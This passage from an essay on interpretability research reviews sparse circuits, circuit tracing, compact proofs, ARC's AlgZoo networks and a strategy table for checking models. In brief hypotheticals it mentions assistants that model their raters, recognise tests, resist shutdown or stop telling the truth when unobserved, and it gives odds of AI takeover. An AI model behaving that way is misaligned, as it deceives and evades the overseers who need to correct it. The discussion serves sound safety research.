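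Small circuits can also misrepresent the model they came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment on small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, following a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this task. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

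Drori's clearest result concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". He searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could succeed on these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences with two names of the same gender, where the rules give different answers, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. But many of the 77 searches that produced a good circuit found one that used the second rule.

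Drori concludes that the flaw is in the search method rather than in sparse training. He set the unused components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for sparse training. It finds that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

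Anthropic's method for explaining existing models gives up some of this precision to work on much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a replacement model, which replaces the layers of ordinary neurons with a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder. Researchers can then graph how features in the replacement model lead to a particular answer. On a production model, Anthropic found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it chose its highlighted examples from these successes. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain where attention heads look, and that it needs a separate graph for each prompt to get clean circuits.

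A replacement can also give the right answer through a different computation from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose circuit is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. If an assistant first predicted its rater's reaction and then used that prediction to choose an answer, a graph with this fault could connect the question directly to the answer. A researcher might conclude that the assistant made no such prediction.

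### Measuring what an explanation is worth

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Where an explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the missing part takes whatever value would lower accuracy most. A good explanation therefore leads to a short proof of a high bound.

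Each of the 151 transformers reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They are right 99.92% of the time on average. They work by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 49 in the same input.

The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that these models consist of a few separate paths. Gross and colleagues proved that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. Each simpler sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves on the order of $64^3$ combinations, or about 260,000. An even shorter proof groups all sufficiently small numbers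 together and assumes the worst case in the group each time.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

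The last column counts the values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation is right. The first bit of understanding cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts computation by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. The bottom two rows show that knowing more about the model can also improve the bound with roughly the same amount of computation. The bound tended to be tighter when an approximation in these proofs was closer to what a model does, though Gross and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive.

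The main obstacle was noise. Gross and colleagues have to multiply four matrices to describe how the model assigns attention. A simple approximation of the product has only a small error. But if they approximate each matrix separately and assume the errors combine in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees nothing.

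This is a precise version of Steiner's worry about weak connections. Imagine $n$ unexplained connections, each of which can change an output by up to $\varepsilon$. If their effects are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

In the worst case they all push the same way, and the total is

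$$\varepsilon n$$

With 10,000 connections and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the effects total 1 if they mostly cancel and 100 if they all add up. A scientist can usually assume that they cancel, but an auditor who wants a guarantee needs an explanation of why they do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short one exists.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations from any source, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. They are less suited to proving that a model is safe, because a proof needs a formal statement of what it proves. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to formalise, but nobody has a comparable definition of scheming. Gross and colleagues studied models with one attention head and no ordinary neurons, and report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

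### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has a demanding definition of full understanding. It considers a trained model explained when someone can estimate how well the model does its task by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to people who hope to understand language models completely. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but has not managed to understand the next largest it has seriously worked on, which has 432.

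These networks take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The smallest one that ARC describes takes lists of two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC worked out its behaviour region by region and estimated that it is wrong on about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

ARC then counted how many coincidences the explanation relies on. A weight that is positive but could as easily have been negative counts as one bit of surprise. The signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits, and four comparisons add 4 more. Two pairs of numbers also have to agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, which adds 22 bits and brings the total to 40. ARC says it fully understands a network when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights. For this network, 40 is plausibly about right. The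 number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a deeper network, an explanation that goes through them one by one would accumulate far more surprise than training could account for.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and finds the second largest of ten numbers, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC found that several neurons compute things like the largest number so far, leaving out one particular number. This is a sensible approach, because the second largest number becomes the maximum once the largest is left out. But this account covers only 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have many strong connections, and ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. After ARC published the network, at least two readers worked out more of how it behaves, but neither had clearly produced such an estimate by their last comments.

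ARC's standard is much stricter than many safety questions require. Those five neurons are enough to confirm that some part of the network keeps track of a maximum. They are not enough to confirm that the network *never* computes the average of its inputs, because the other eleven neurons might help compute it. This is a problem even in a network whose 432 parameters would all fit on a single page.

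*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) provides some support for ARC's approach. It reports that, for wide networks with random weights, analysing the weights can give a better estimate of average output than running the network on samples with the same amount of computing. Random networks are probably the easier case, because training hasn't given them any structure to explain. The paper conjectures that something similar is possible for any network, if the method also has access to the process that selected its weights.

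ARC wants algorithms to find the explanations and doesn't require people to understand them, so its approach avoids Steiner's objection to *humans* understanding a network in fine detail. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director presents the work as a backup plan. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then have only months or years to find something else, so doing some of the thinking in advance would help. If ARC could explain why a model tells the truth in training, it might be able to predict that the model will stop telling the truth when it no longer believes it is being trained.

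He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses, but with odds like these, the work can be a good use of a small group's time even though it will probably fail. But a developer who has to decide about a model this year can't rely on it.

### Does understanding also speed up AI?

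Understanding how networks work may also help people build better ones. In the discussion of DeepMind's change of direction, one commenter suspected that curiosity had been a main driver of AI progress and was reluctant to encourage more of it, even among safety researchers. Another replied that deep learning advanced when the field stopped trying to understand cognition and pursued measurable performance, but admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory.

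The AlgZoo results give the concern some support. Once ARC understood its 10-parameter network, it could write down weights that make no mistakes. The 32-parameter network is right 98.5% of the time, and ARC's analysis of it led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy. ARC only partially understood the 432-parameter network but could still design one that reaches 99%, using 22 neurons instead of 16. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise used their explanation of the Sokoban network to make it solve much larger boards.

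None of this has an obvious counterpart in frontier models so far. The sparse models that people understand best need far more computing power than ordinary ones, so they give nobody a competitive advantage. The concern is mainly about what happens if the research succeeds, because a method that could explain a large model completely would probably also expose its inefficiencies. If the method could also reliably find misalignment, that would very likely be worth some acceleration of AI capabilities. The worse outcome is a partial understanding that helps people improve models but can't show that something is absent from them. ARC is roughly at that point with its 432-parameter model.

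Targeted checks carry less of this risk because the knowledge they produce is less general. Developers who learn whether an assistant predicts its raters' reactions gain little insight into how to make it more capable. Task-led work falls in between because some of its tasks, such as finding out why an agent misbehaves, also help developers build better products.

### Choosing a strategy

A developer's choice depends mostly on what kind of claim it needs to settle and how soon. It also depends on the stakes, which determine how much remaining doubt is acceptable. The time estimates in the table are rough judgements.

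| Claim | Stakes | Time available | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is present, e.g. the model recognises tests | Low to moderate | Days | Task-led work with simple methods, such as a probe and a baseline |
| Something caused a behaviour, e.g. a conflict between instructions made an agent resist shutdown | Moderate | Days to weeks | Task-led work, starting with the model's written reasoning and changes to the prompt |
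| Something caused a behaviour, and a decision to release the model depends on it | High | Weeks to months | A targeted check with interventions, repeated on new kinds of input |
| Something is absent, e.g. planning beyond the episode | High | Weeks to months | A targeted check of the easiest premise to refute, alongside monitoring. The result is a probability, not a guarantee |
| Something is absent, and people need a guarantee | Extreme | Years, if it is possible | A complete mechanistic account or automated explanations. Neither is available for large models, so a developer who needs the guarantee now should hold the model back |
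| Training tends to produce something | Any | Long enough to train several models | Training experiments, with complete accounts of small networks as a source of hypotheses |
| Nobody has yet described the danger | Unknown | Open-ended | Exploration and basic research, followed by targeted checks of whatever turns up |
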